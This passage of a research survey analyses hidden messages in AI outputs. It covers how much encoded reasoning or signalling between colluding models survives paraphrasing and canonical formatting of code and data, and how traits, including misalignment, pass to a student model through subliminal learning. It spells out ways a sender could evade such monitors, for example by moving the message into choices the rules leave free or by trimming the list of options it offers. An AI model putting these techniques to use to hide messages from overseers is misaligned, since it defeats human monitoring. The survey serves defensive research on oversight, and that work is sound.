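The two subtracted terms are the receiver's remaining uncertainty. She doesn't know whether a message came through intact, and if it didn't, any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages could be the right one. For a 30-bit message that the decoder recovers 10 per cent of the time, the capacity is 30 − 0.33 − 27.14, or about 2.5 bits. This is a little less than 10 per cent of 30 because she doesn't know which messages are intact.

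The formula assumes that a message with any error is completely scrambled, so it can underestimate the capacity. If a decoder got each of the 30 bits right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would recover the whole message only 4 per cent of the time. The formula would then give about 1 bit, even though about 16 bits of information had got through. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and found that the choice of estimate made little difference to their results.

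Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterward, nearly all schemes carried fewer than two bits, and only those that hurt quality the most carried more than one. The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 bytes, so at most 3 bits per kilobyte survived.

Under those conditions, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to reword the text, showed it the original question, and told it to keep only the information that helped to answer the question. They also had a model score how suspicious each answer looked, and penalised answers with high scores.

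The penalty matters because a paraphraser can miss even an obvious message. If the decoder and the paraphraser each spot an n-bit message independently with probability q, the message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly nq(1 − q) bits. For a 30-bit message, that is 2.7 bits when q is 0.9 and 7.5 bits when q is 0.5. The penalty ruled out the most blatant schemes, but a scheme that didn't look suspicious still carried about two bits per answer.

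Paraphrasing also reduced the performance of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval by 8 per cent, but had little effect on the maths explanations. Roger and Greenblatt expected the loss to be negligible for many tasks whose value lies in the ideas, such as planning or maths, and larger for tasks such as poetry, where the exact words matter.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

At 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of paraphrased text would still carry about 300 bits. With good error correction, that is enough for two 128-bit encryption keys. Paraphrasing therefore slows a leak but doesn't stop it, and a model that writes all day produces far more than 100 kilobytes.

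The low rate limits encoded reasoning more. Each 4.2-bit result in the puzzle about presidents would need about 1.4 kilobytes of text, or roughly 300 tokens of prose. Paraphrasing imposes this limit only if each stretch of reasoning is rewritten before the model reads it back. Roger and Greenblatt suggested doing so at several points in a long chain. They estimated that using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's text would add 5 per cent to the cost and 50 per cent to the waiting time, at October 2023 prices and speeds.

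The 13.3-bit signal between two colluding models would take about 4.4 kilobytes, so 100 kilobytes could carry 22 of them.

Comparing the 3 bits per kilobyte with the entropy of about 615 bits per 1,000 bytes that Roger and Greenblatt measured in model answers does not show that paraphrasing removes 99.5 per cent of the hidden information. The entropy is an upper limit for any hiding method in unaltered text, while the 3 bits are what six particular schemes achieved in rewritten text. The four schemes based on instructions never tried to hide more than 30 bits in an answer, so most of the 615 bits were never used.

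A better scheme might get more hidden information through the same paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt note that advanced models, after long training, might find strategies that rely on knowledge of language that people can't easily elicit from them. The upper limit for paraphrased text would be the entropy of everything the paraphraser preserves, which their experiment didn't measure.

### Weak and strong paraphrasers

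Roger and Greenblatt deliberately used a paraphraser weaker than GPT-4, because a strong one might detect the hidden message and keep it. A weaker paraphraser is easier to trust because it can't decode the message, but it may also lose whatever made the strong model's answer good.

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5's paraphrases of GPT-4's explanations kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. They also did better than explanations GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so GPT-3.5 was using GPT-4's reasoning. But the gap between the two models was modest. Paraphrasing could reduce performance much more if the best model that can't hide messages is far weaker than the models whose text it has to rewrite.

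A paraphraser can also learn to expose a hidden message instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning in which private code words stood for heads and tails. They rewarded it for narrowing the gap between the receiver and a sentinel that didn't know the code, and penalised it for changing the receiver's answer. The gap almost disappeared because the sentinel could now use the reasoning too. A second paraphraser, trained without that reward, helped the sentinel much less.

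This approach suits a monitor who wants to know what the model is thinking as well as interrupt it. However, the training requires the same things as measuring the gap, and the researchers tried it only on a simple task with four code words.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained with a paraphraser might learn codes that survive paraphrasing. It suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If performance doesn't fall, that is some evidence that the model isn't relying on encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser produces encoded reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and then switch to a very different one, in the hope that a code that survives the first would fail with the second.

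Models may also adapt to paraphrasing after training. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting cut message recovery on an established channel between frontier agents from 98.8 to 45 per cent, but it did not stop agents that could adapt to the rewriter.

The AI developer Anthropic uses paraphrasing to test for encoded reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues, it collects a model's reasoning, has another model paraphrase it, and trains the original base model separately on each version. If the model trained on the original reasoning performs better, the exact wording may have carried useful information.

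Anwar and colleagues argue that both results are hard to interpret. If there is no difference, the paraphraser may have preserved the code, or the base model may never have learned to use it. A difference may arise because the paraphraser dropped ordinary reasoning steps. The 8 per cent loss on AlpacaEval shows that paraphrasing can reduce quality even when the text hides nothing.

### Why code resists paraphrasing

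Careless paraphrasing usually makes a prose answer slightly worse, but it can stop a program from working with a single change. Roger and Greenblatt describe two limits on a paraphraser, both of which are severe in code.

To remove hidden information from code without breaking it, a paraphraser has to understand what the code does. Suppose a program calls `reserve_stock(order)` and then `charge_card(order)`. If the calls don't affect each other, their order can carry one bit, and the paraphraser can remove it by choosing the order at random. But if `charge_card` needs a reservation number that `reserve_stock` creates, swapping them breaks the program. The paraphraser may have to read several other files to find out whether the calls depend on each other. If it still can't tell, the safe choice is to keep the original order, which leaves any hidden bit in place.

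The second limit is that a paraphraser may be unable to produce an equally good replacement. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in a cryptographic program. About one number in 178 between 2²⁵⁵ and 2²⁵⁶ is prime, so a free choice among those primes can carry about 247 bits. Even if the number looks suspicious, a paraphraser may be unable to generate another suitable one. With a program that finds primes, it still can't safely replace a number that other systems already rely on. The same problem occurs in prose when a strong model picks an unusual example of an abstract idea and a weaker model can't produce another.

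Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the original model for choices that are hard to paraphrase. An evaluator could object to a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library, or to an obscure example where a standard one would do. It could also enforce coding standards that reduce optional choices, such as the order of calls.

They didn't test any of this on code. They cautioned that code might be harder to paraphrase than their two datasets and might need reliable standardisation, but they were unsure how well that would work.

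### How often rewriting breaks a program

Later studies have asked models to refactor code, which means rewriting it without changing what it does. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) tested this on 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems and counted a program as broken if it failed any of its tests. Five medium-sized models broke between 24 and 58 per cent of the programs. On a sample of 1,000, Claude Sonnet broke 15 per cent, and a coding agent built on it broke about 5 per cent.

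The agent was safer partly because it changed less. It mostly renamed variables, reorganised code to follow conventions and adjusted the spacing. That could still remove a lot of hidden information, since names accounted for about three-quarters of the entropy in the short Python script considered earlier. But a message hidden in the program's loops or the order of its calls would be more likely to survive light edits like these than a more extensive rewrite.

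Newer models break code less often when they rewrite it. In *REFINE* (2026), three model configurations refactored code successfully in 92 to 98 per cent of 450 cases. The remaining errors can be hard to notice. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) reports that 1,070 of 59,489 unit tests (small checks of one part of a program) failed in an experiment on repeated refactoring. A faulty rewrite typically left most of the function working but failed in unusual cases, such as empty input. A monitor whose tests don't cover those cases would accept the faulty version.

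If the tests catch the fault, the monitor can have the program rewritten again. Falling back on the original program instead would let the whole hidden message through. If each file hides a 128-bit message, and the monitor keeps the original for 5 per cent of files and destroys the message in the rest, about 6 bits per file would remain by Roger and Greenblatt's formula.

### What refactoring leaves of a hidden mark

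Watermarks again provide a way to measure what survives paraphrasing. *RoCoMark* (November 2026) presents a four-bit watermark for Python functions, trained on model-written refactorings to survive them. The table uses Roger and Greenblatt's formula to convert results from RoCoMark and from Choi and colleagues' refactoring test into remaining capacity.

| Mark and rewriter | Payload | Whole message recovered | Remaining capacity |
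|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24 bits per file | 32.8% | 7.0 bits |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24 bits per file | 1.6% | 0.3 bits |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 24 bits per file | 0% | 0 bits |
| *RoCoMark*, MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4 bits per function | 46% | 0.9 bits |
| *RoCoMark* before training on rewrites, mildest instructions | 4 bits per function | 57% | 1.3 bits |
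| *RoCoMark* before training on rewrites, strongest instructions | 4 bits per function | 31% | 0.4 bits |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which removed nearly all the hidden information from prose in 2023, did much worse on code than the stronger models. A weak rewriter may therefore be easier to trust but less able to rewrite code.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about strong rewriters. A random guess recovers a four-bit message one time in 16, but almost never recovers a 24-bit message. The RoCoMark researchers also counted only rewrites that passed checks of their syntax, interface and behaviour. Choi and colleagues told the models to keep the behaviour identical but reported no tests of the rewritten programs, so some of the more thorough rewrites may not have worked.

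The RoCoMark detector correctly recovered an average of 75.3 per cent of the bits across five rewriting models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged the hidden message most, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 damaged it least. The rewriting instructions also affected how much of the message survived. The mildest led mainly to small changes in variables and expressions, while the strongest asked for changes to names, loops and the flow of the program together. In one example, the rewriter renamed the variables but kept the loop, and all four bits survived.

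If the functions averaged 300 bytes, 0.9 bits per function would be 3 bits per kilobyte, the same as Roger and Greenblatt's limit for prose. The match is a coincidence, since the two tests were very different, but it doesn't support the idea that code's lower entropy makes hidden information easier to remove by rewriting. A program has fewer free choices than prose of the same length, but a rewriter has more reason to leave them unchanged.

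Rewriting by small models also leaves much of a statistical watermark in place. In *SWaRL* (2026), refactoring by models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters lowered the AUROC of ordinary green-list marks by 14 to 17 per cent and that of SWEET by 11 to 17 per cent. A detector that still works after rewriting is evidence that some of the original token choices survived.

### Telling the paraphraser what to flatten

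Ordinary paraphrasing is meant to preserve the content of a text, including any message the content carries. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals in the content of a model's reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in its wording.

They then told the paraphraser which feature of the reasoning carried the signal and asked it to flatten that feature while keeping the rest of the meaning. The table shows how often the receiver recovered the whole message from reasoning about GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

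| Model | Ordinary paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% |

Targeted paraphrasing cut message accuracy by 58 to 72 percentage points. The messages averaged only four or five bits, so some of the remaining successes could be lucky guesses. The test covered three models, one set of questions and one feature of the reasoning.

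The paraphraser also had information that a monitor may lack. A monitor who doesn't know where the message is could standardize many features of the text at once, but would risk removing useful parts of the reasoning. Removing all of the reasoning would hurt performance, since the models' accuracy on GPQA fell by 20 to 33 percentage points when Zhou and May asked for answers without written reasoning.

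In code, a targeted instruction might require the rewriter always to store recent results in memory, so that the choice between memory and a file could no longer carry a bit. The rewriter would then have to change the program's design without breaking it, which is harder than renaming variables. If the original program used a file for a good reason, such as keeping the results after a restart, the change would also make the program worse.

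## What canonical formatting removes and what it leaves

A monitor can also rewrite outputs by fixed rules, such as putting the terms of every sum in alphabetical order, so that equivalent outputs become identical. A set of such rules is a function c that turns one output into another. It produces a canonical form if it never changes what an output means or does, and if

c(x) = c(y) whenever x and y are equivalent.

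Suppose a hidden message affects only which of several versions of a program a model writes, and canonical formatting turns all of them into the same text. The receiver gets that text whatever the message was, so the remaining capacity is zero. Neither error correction nor a longer program can help the sender.

Real tools achieve this for some kinds of choice and not for others.

### From invisible characters to equivalent constructs

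Some choices don't show on a screen. A line of code can end with or without a space, so a 100-line file could hide 100 bits this way. A Cyrillic "а" also looks just like a Latin "a". A short program can delete trailing spaces and zero-width characters, and reject letters from unexpected alphabets. Readers of English code lose nothing, but Persian spelling and some emoji need zero-width characters.

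Formatters such as Black for Python and clang-format for C standardise indentation, spacing and line breaks. Even for layout, Black's output isn't fully canonical, because it usually keeps a single blank line between two statements in a function. Each gap between statements can therefore hold up to one bit. A tool can remove these bits by printing the program afresh from its parse tree, but this also removes the blank lines that group related statements for readers.

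Language models seem to need layout much less than people do. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) found that removing layout from code saved tokens without making models perform worse. Its tool strips the formatting before the code goes to a model, then adds standard formatting to the model's output so people can read it.

Sorting tools, such as isort for Python imports, remove any bits a model hides in the order of a list. Sorting also removes any grouping the programmer chose, and it can break the program if one import affects another.

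Renaming removes more bits than formatting does, but it also makes the code harder for people to read. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, replaced the names of local variables, parameters and nested functions with `v0`, `v1` and so on. They kept the names of top-level functions and classes, because the tests call these by name, and they didn't change text such as error messages. A reviewer then has to work out, for example, that `v3` is the monthly total.

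The table applies these steps to the short script that prints monthly totals.

| After this step | Bits by counting | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | 24.5 | 9.1 |
| Sort the six imports | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Replace the four names | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Fix the three idioms | 0 | 0 |

Sorting the imports removes 9.5 bits if every order is counted equally, but less than one bit of entropy, because most programmers would have sorted them anyway. A monitor who wants to limit a well-disguised message therefore gains far more from renaming, the step that makes code hardest for people to read. To avoid this problem, the monitor can give people the original and give only the stripped version to a model that might be colluding with the writer. Barkhordar and Thapa note that some monitoring schemes already strip code before another model reviews it.

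Deleting comments removes a file's prose, which can hold nearly half of the file's entropy, but also the programmer's reasons for the code. When Barkhordar and Thapa deleted comments, documentation and type annotations, and standardised names and layout, average program length fell by 16 to 58 per cent, depending on the model. Every program from the five main models gave the same test result as before.

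Unused code is harder to remove safely. A tool can easily find a variable that is never read, but a function that looks unused may still be called, because a Python program can assemble a function's name while it runs and then call that function.

Ten independent functions can appear in 10! orders, so their order can hide 21.8 bits. Black leaves functions where the programmer put them. To standardise the order of statements, a tool first has to work out which ones affect each other. Compilers do this routinely, but a standard order may separate steps that a reader would want to see together.

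Reordering and renaming interfere with each other. If a tool numbers names by where they first appear, the names depend on the order of the statements, and if it then sorts the statements alphabetically, that order depends on the names. The tool can first sort the statements with their names blanked out, but it then needs another rule to order statements that look the same.

Finally, a tool can rewrite equivalent constructs in a single form, for example by turning every `x = x + 1` into `x += 1`. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) presents 13 rules for C that standardise layout and names, reduce the variety of data types and simplify loops and branches. The resulting code is still fairly readable, though the programmer may have had a reason for choosing the original form.

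The watermark that Choi and colleagues designed includes a canonical formatting step. Before hiding its 24 bits, their program puts all variable names in one style, writes every comparison in the same direction and sorts the terms of sums, so that the detector can later find the places where the bits are hidden. A monitor who applied this step alone to a marked file should erase the whole message.

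### Formatters and normalisers tested on code

A tool that standardises only one kind of choice does little to stop a sender who repeats the message in another kind. Nie and colleagues put their mark in both names and constructs, then edited the marked Python programs in four ways.

| Edit | Mark still detected |
|---|---|
| Black reformats the program | 97–100% |
| A program gives variables random names | 96–99% |
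| The refactoring tool pyrefact restructures it | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o rewrites it | 51–54% |

Replacing the original names with random ones destroys the information in them as thoroughly as renaming them `v0` and `v1` would, but the detector could still read the copy encoded in the choice of constructs. Pyrefact changes constructs to tidy the code, not to put every program in a canonical form, so it left many marked choices unchanged.

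Black did much more damage to two other watermarks in the same tests. SWEET failed because formatting changed its token boundaries, and the other failed because it used formatting as part of its signal. A message hidden by arithmetic coding would be just as fragile, because its receiver needs the exact tokens.

Choi and colleagues also showed that error correction can make up for the loss of one kind of choice. They changed every instance of one construct at a time, such as the direction of comparisons. In their longest files, the whole message survived in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the construct.

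Barkhordar and Thapa measured how much of each model's style was left after a much more thorough clean-up, though they hid nothing in the programs. They compared pairs of solutions that two different models wrote for the same short Python problem. At most 2 per cent of the pairs were identical before the clean-up. Afterwards, 7 to 11 per cent were identical when one of the models was GPT-5, and 26 to 33 per cent were identical for three pairings of other models.

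For the pairs that still differed, a simple trained classifier correctly identified which model had written which solution 93 to 96 per cent of the time when the pair included GPT-5, and 58 to 83 per cent of the time otherwise. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Even without comments, GPT-5's programs were usually longer than those of some other models.

Before the clean-up, GPT-5, without training on the task, could pick out its own solution from a pair with Grok 4 Fast 82 per cent of the time, mostly by choosing the one with documentation. Afterwards it scored 45 per cent, no better than chance, while the trained classifier scored 94 per cent on the same pairing. Cleaning up code may therefore stop a model from casually recognising and favouring its own work, but a receiver trained to use the remaining differences could still read them.

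Horlboge and colleagues found a similar gap with human programmers. They collected 240 C programs from 30 people, who had each solved the same eight contest problems. They trained two attribution programs on the solutions to seven of the problems, then tested whether the programs could identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. With comments removed and the layout standardised, the programs identified the right person for 69 and 75 per cent of the files. The 13 rules cut these figures to 20 and 15 per cent.

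But when the researchers retrained both attribution programs on a mixture of original and normalised code, accuracy recovered to 53 per cent. That figure averages the results for both kinds of file. If the programs were as accurate on the original files as before, they attributed about 30 to 38 per cent of the normalised ones correctly, still around ten times the rate expected from guessing among 30 people.

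### Why no tool can finish the job

Adding more rules brings a tool closer to a canonical form, but no tool can produce one for every program in an ordinary programming language. This is true even though a canonical form is easy to define, for example as the shortest equivalent program, or the first alphabetically if there are several.

To see why, take any program R and write two others. The first runs forever and prints nothing. The second runs R and then prints "done". They behave identically only if R never finishes. A tool that computed canonical forms would give them the same form only in that case, so comparing the two forms would show whether R finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every R.

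Rice's theorem extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no tool can decide for every program whether it behaves the same as a given one. Horlboge and colleagues used this to prove that perfect anonymisation of code is impossible. If the anonymised versions of two equivalent programs by different authors differed at all, someone could use the difference to tell the authors apart. A perfect anonymiser would therefore have to turn all equivalent programs into the same canonical form, and comparing those forms would decide equivalence.

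The theorem rules out a perfect tool for all programs, but it doesn't determine how much information will get past a monitor. A tool could still work on every program that a particular company writes. A monitor could also require code in a restricted style and reject everything else.

In some restricted languages, such as algebraic formulas made only of sums and products, a computer can find a canonical form for every expression. Multiplying out the brackets and sorting the terms turns both (a + b)² and a(a + 2b) + b² into a² + 2ab + b². Lean's `ring` tactic proves equalities in a similar way.

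Logical formulas have canonical forms too, because two formulas are equivalent exactly when they have the same truth table. But the table doubles with each added input, reaching about a million rows for 20 inputs and about a trillion for 40, so a canonical form can exist but take too long to compute this way.

### A canonical form for JSON

Data formats are easier to standardise because they don't compute anything. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), designed for digital signatures. A signature covers exact bytes, so the signer and the checker need to write the same record as the same bytes.

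JCS removes all spacing between the parts of a record and sorts the keys, including those in nested records. Each number gets one spelling, so `4.50` becomes `4.5` and `2e-3` becomes `0.002`. Numbers also have limited precision, which turns `333333333.33333329` into `333333333.3333333`. Most characters in text must appear as themselves, so the six-character code `\u0042` becomes a plain "B".

For the ten-key delivery record described earlier, JCS removes the 21.8 bits in the order of the keys. It also removes up to 200 bits from a 200-letter note in which each letter could be written plainly or as a code. But it leaves all 138 bits, calculated by counting the possible choices, in the empty fields, the surplus digits of the weight and the random identifier.

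These bits remain because JCS applies the same formatting rules whatever a record's values mean. It keeps the order of items in a list, since the order may matter. It keeps the text `"055"` even if the receiving program reads it as the number 55. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and JCS preserves whichever the writer used. A monitor who knows what each field is for can add stricter rules, such as rounding the weight or sorting a list of parcels.

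Canonical formatting is slightly less convenient for people. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of an address with its fields in the order name, street, city, postcode, state. JCS puts the street first and the name third, and prints everything on one line, which makes errors harder to track down.

### The choice among acceptable answers

Even a perfect canonical form leaves the model free to choose among answers that aren't equivalent. Suppose a user asks for a way to speed up a slow report, and eight designs would be acceptable. Each design can have its own canonical form, so the choice among them can carry three bits. In general, a free choice among M acceptable answers can carry up to log₂ M bits. A travel assistant that could reasonably recommend any of 32 hotels can hide five bits in its choice, and a project with 20 design decisions, each with four good options, can hide 40 bits.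 As with wording, the limit is lower if the monitor knows that the model normally favours some answers.

What canonical formatting removes depends on which programs the monitor counts as equivalent. Two sorting programs may return the same list, but one may take a thousand times as long. If the monitor ignores speed, it could convert both to the same canonical form, but this might replace a fast program with a slow one. If the monitor takes speed into account, the choice of algorithm can still carry information.

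Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, likewise concludes that standard formatting of messages between agents leaves this capacity in place unless an enforced rule also determines which valid answer the sender gives.

A rule for choosing one answer works well when a trusted program can list all the acceptable ones. For example, if a driver has to visit six towns, the program can check all 720 orders, keep the shortest routes and pick the first one alphabetically. Only one answer is then acceptable, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The model's suggestion no longer affects the result, so this step doesn't need a model.

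The rule fails if the model draws up the list of options. Suppose the rule is to take the first of the eight report designs alphabetically, but the fifth encodes the model's message. The model can leave the first four off the list. Unless someone else notices that those four would also have worked, the choice still carries three bits.

Having the monitor choose at random from the model's shortlist reduces the hidden information only a little. The model and its receiver can divide the eight designs into four pairs beforehand. The model then offers one pair as the shortlist, and the receiver can identify that pair from whichever design the monitor picks. The model can still send two bits instead of three.

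For most programming tasks, nobody can list all the acceptable programs. A rule such as "use the shortest program that works" can't always be followed, because no general method can find that program. Finding the shortest formal proof is easier in principle, because a proof checker can test every candidate in order of length. But if a proof has 20 steps and each could be any of 50, there are about 10³⁴ candidates of that length. Checking the proof and then discarding it takes much less computation than searching for the shortest one.

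Partial rules are more practical. A company could require all its programs to store recent results in memory, which might reduce the eight designs for the report to two and the capacity to one bit. Someone other than the model must decide when to allow an exception, because otherwise the model could hide information in whether it claims one. If a model normally claims an exception one time in ten, that choice can carry up to 0.47 bits.

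### Certainty and noise

Canonical formatting removes all the hidden information from the choices it covers and none from the rest. Paraphrasing can change almost any choice, including the wording of comments, but seldom removes all the information. The table compares the two methods for a text with 1,000 independent choices, each between two equally likely forms.

| What the monitor does | Largest remaining payload |
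|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 bits |
| Fixes 900 of the choices | 100 bits |
| Swaps 10% of all choices at random | 531 bits |
| Swaps 40% of all choices at random | 29 bits |
| Fixes 900 and swaps 10% of the rest | 53 bits |
| Fixes 900 and swaps 40% of the rest | 3 bits |

A paraphraser that rewrites heavily can leave less room for a hidden message than an incomplete canonical form, but a monitor can't be sure in advance how heavily it will rewrite. How much of the message survives also depends heavily on how it was hidden. *SWaRL* presents a code watermark trained with reinforcement learning. When a small model refactored the marked programs, the detector's AUROC fell by only 3 to 9 per cent, less than for SWEET or ordinary green-list marks. Canonical formatting works equally well against every sender, however well trained, who hides information in a choice it fixes, but a sender who knows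 the rules can move the message to the remaining choices.

If a monitor uses both methods, it makes sense to apply the fixed rules last. The rules then also standardise anything the paraphraser added, which matters if the paraphraser is a model that might collude. Anyone can check the result by running the rules again, since text already in canonical form won't change. A paraphrase can't be checked this way because there is no single right answer to compare it with.

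Canonical formatting is certain to remove the variation its rules cover only if the software applies those rules correctly. Barkhordar and Thapa had to correct their normaliser twice. One version left some names unchanged, so any bits hidden in those names would have survived, and the next broke imports inside functions.

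## Traits passed between models through training data

Paraphrasing and canonical formatting are meant to stop a reader from recovering a hidden message, but text can also pass traits to a model that trains on it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's output picks up one of the teacher's traits, such as a preference for owls, even when the output never mentions that trait.

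In their main experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this check removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that such students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

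Training on any numbers might change which animals a model names, so Cloud and colleagues trained a control student on numbers from a model that had not been given the instruction. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. In another test, they fine-tuned the teacher to be broadly misaligned and removed numbers with bad associations from its lists, but the student still became misaligned.

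The effect depended on a shared starting point, and attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that if the two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

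### Small biases over many samples

A short function has no room for a 128-bit key, but a trait can be spread across many outputs. Identifying one animal out of 1,000 takes at most ten bits. If each number list gives a thousandth of a bit of evidence about the teacher model's favourite animal, 10,000 lists give ten bits. This can happen without any intent to hide information, because the instruction to favour an animal slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates.

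Each list contains so little evidence of the teacher's trait that it is very hard to detect. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary lists from those written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas. Its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that the two sets did not differ meaningfully.

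That conclusion may hold for single lists but not for the whole set. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.53 means their averages are about 0.11 standard deviations apart, so each list gives about 0.008 bits of evidence. Over 10,000 lists this adds up to about 80 bits, provided that the classifier's small advantage isn't luck.

The teacher can pass on a trait without making random choices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that a preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, although a preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures. Lists written this way have zero entropy for anyone who knows the teacher's instruction, but they still differ from the lists the same model would write without it, and the student learns from that difference.

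Part of the difference is how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the first numbers in 10,000 lists from a biased teacher. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw that followed the biased teacher's frequencies. The order of the numbers was now random, but the new lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Sorting each list would not change these frequencies. Earlier researchers lost most of the effect when they made similar changes to lists for chat models, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

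A student model can learn a trait from far less text if it is trained on more of what the teacher computes. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, gave about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000 texts.

The teacher may not need to supply any text or probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on lists of numbers or invented words that the students had generated themselves, using only a judge model's scores for those lists. The students picked up the judge's preference for a particular animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The effects were small; in one example, the relative probability of two animals' names changed by 7 per cent.

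### Numbers, code and summaries compared

Van der Weijden and colleagues found that lists of single digits transmitted traits more strongly than lists of longer numbers. They had expected the opposite, which would be the case if entropy limited traits as it limits messages. They compared numbers from 0 to 9, 10 to 99 and 0 to 999, which can carry at most 3.3, 6.5 and 10 bits each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect grew as the range shrank for every animal except the panda.

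They suggest that a smaller range of numbers concentrates the signal. In 10,000 lists of ten numbers, each number appears about 10,000 times if the range is 0 to 9, but only about 100 times if it is 0 to 999. With the smaller range, the student is therefore trained on many more examples of any small bias towards a particular digit.

Egan and colleagues replaced the numbers with words from fixed vocabularies and tested nine animals with each vocabulary. The table also lists the largest number of bits one word could carry.

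| Words in the lists | Vocabulary | Most bits per word | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 7,536 | 12.9 | strong for all nine animals |
| Colours | 949 | 9.9 | varied more between animals |
| Minerals | 336 | 8.4 | among the next strongest after names |
| Instruments | 284 | 8.1 | varied more between animals |
| Chemical elements | 118 | 6.9 | among the next strongest after names |

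Lists of chemical elements offered the fewest choices but transmitted traits more strongly than lists of colours. The meanings of first names may partly explain how strongly they transmitted traits. For the teacher model with a preference for lions, a second model that checked for hints of the animal rejected 78 per cent of the name lists, often because they contained names such as Lionel and Leo, and it may have missed subtler hints.

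Code transmits traits too, even without the comments and freely chosen variable names that usually have the most room for a message. Egan and colleagues told the teacher to write no comments and to use standard, minimal variable names, yet students trained on the code still picked up the teacher's favourite animals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also passed on a preference for cats through code, after removing every sample that contained "cat" and having another model look for subtler references.

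It's still unclear whether code transmits traits less strongly than other data. Blank and colleagues note that numbers had the strongest effect in the original study, and van der Weijden and colleagues found that chess moves transmitted less than numbers, though the chess teachers often wrote illegal moves, which may have weakened the signal. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained on both Python and numbers, but they used half as many Python examples and went through them once instead of three times. Egan and colleagues used the same number of examples for each kind of data, but a program is usually much longer than a list of ten numbers. A fair comparison would match the amount of text and measure its entropy.

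The choice of trait often matters more than the kind of data. When the teacher models in Egan and colleagues' study summarised news stories, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all. Students trained on maths reasoning showed little of the trait until the test questions also asked them to reason before answering. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, training on number lists raised the share of Qwen's answers that named Donald Trump from 0.06 to 78 per cent, but made Qwen less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers when the teacher favoured them. Ministral, a model of similar size, showed almost no effect for any trait.

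Students can also pick up a trait other than the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong scored every student on 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other answer had a larger proportional increase in probability than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". A developer who tested only for the teacher's known preference could therefore miss a large change in the student.

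### Paraphrases by a biased model

Unlike number lists, most training text has a meaning. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through wording alone. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared them with copies trained on paraphrases the model wrote without the instruction.

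| Teacher's favourite | Extra preference in the student | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | yes |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | yes |
| Owl | 3.6 points | no |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | yes |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | yes |

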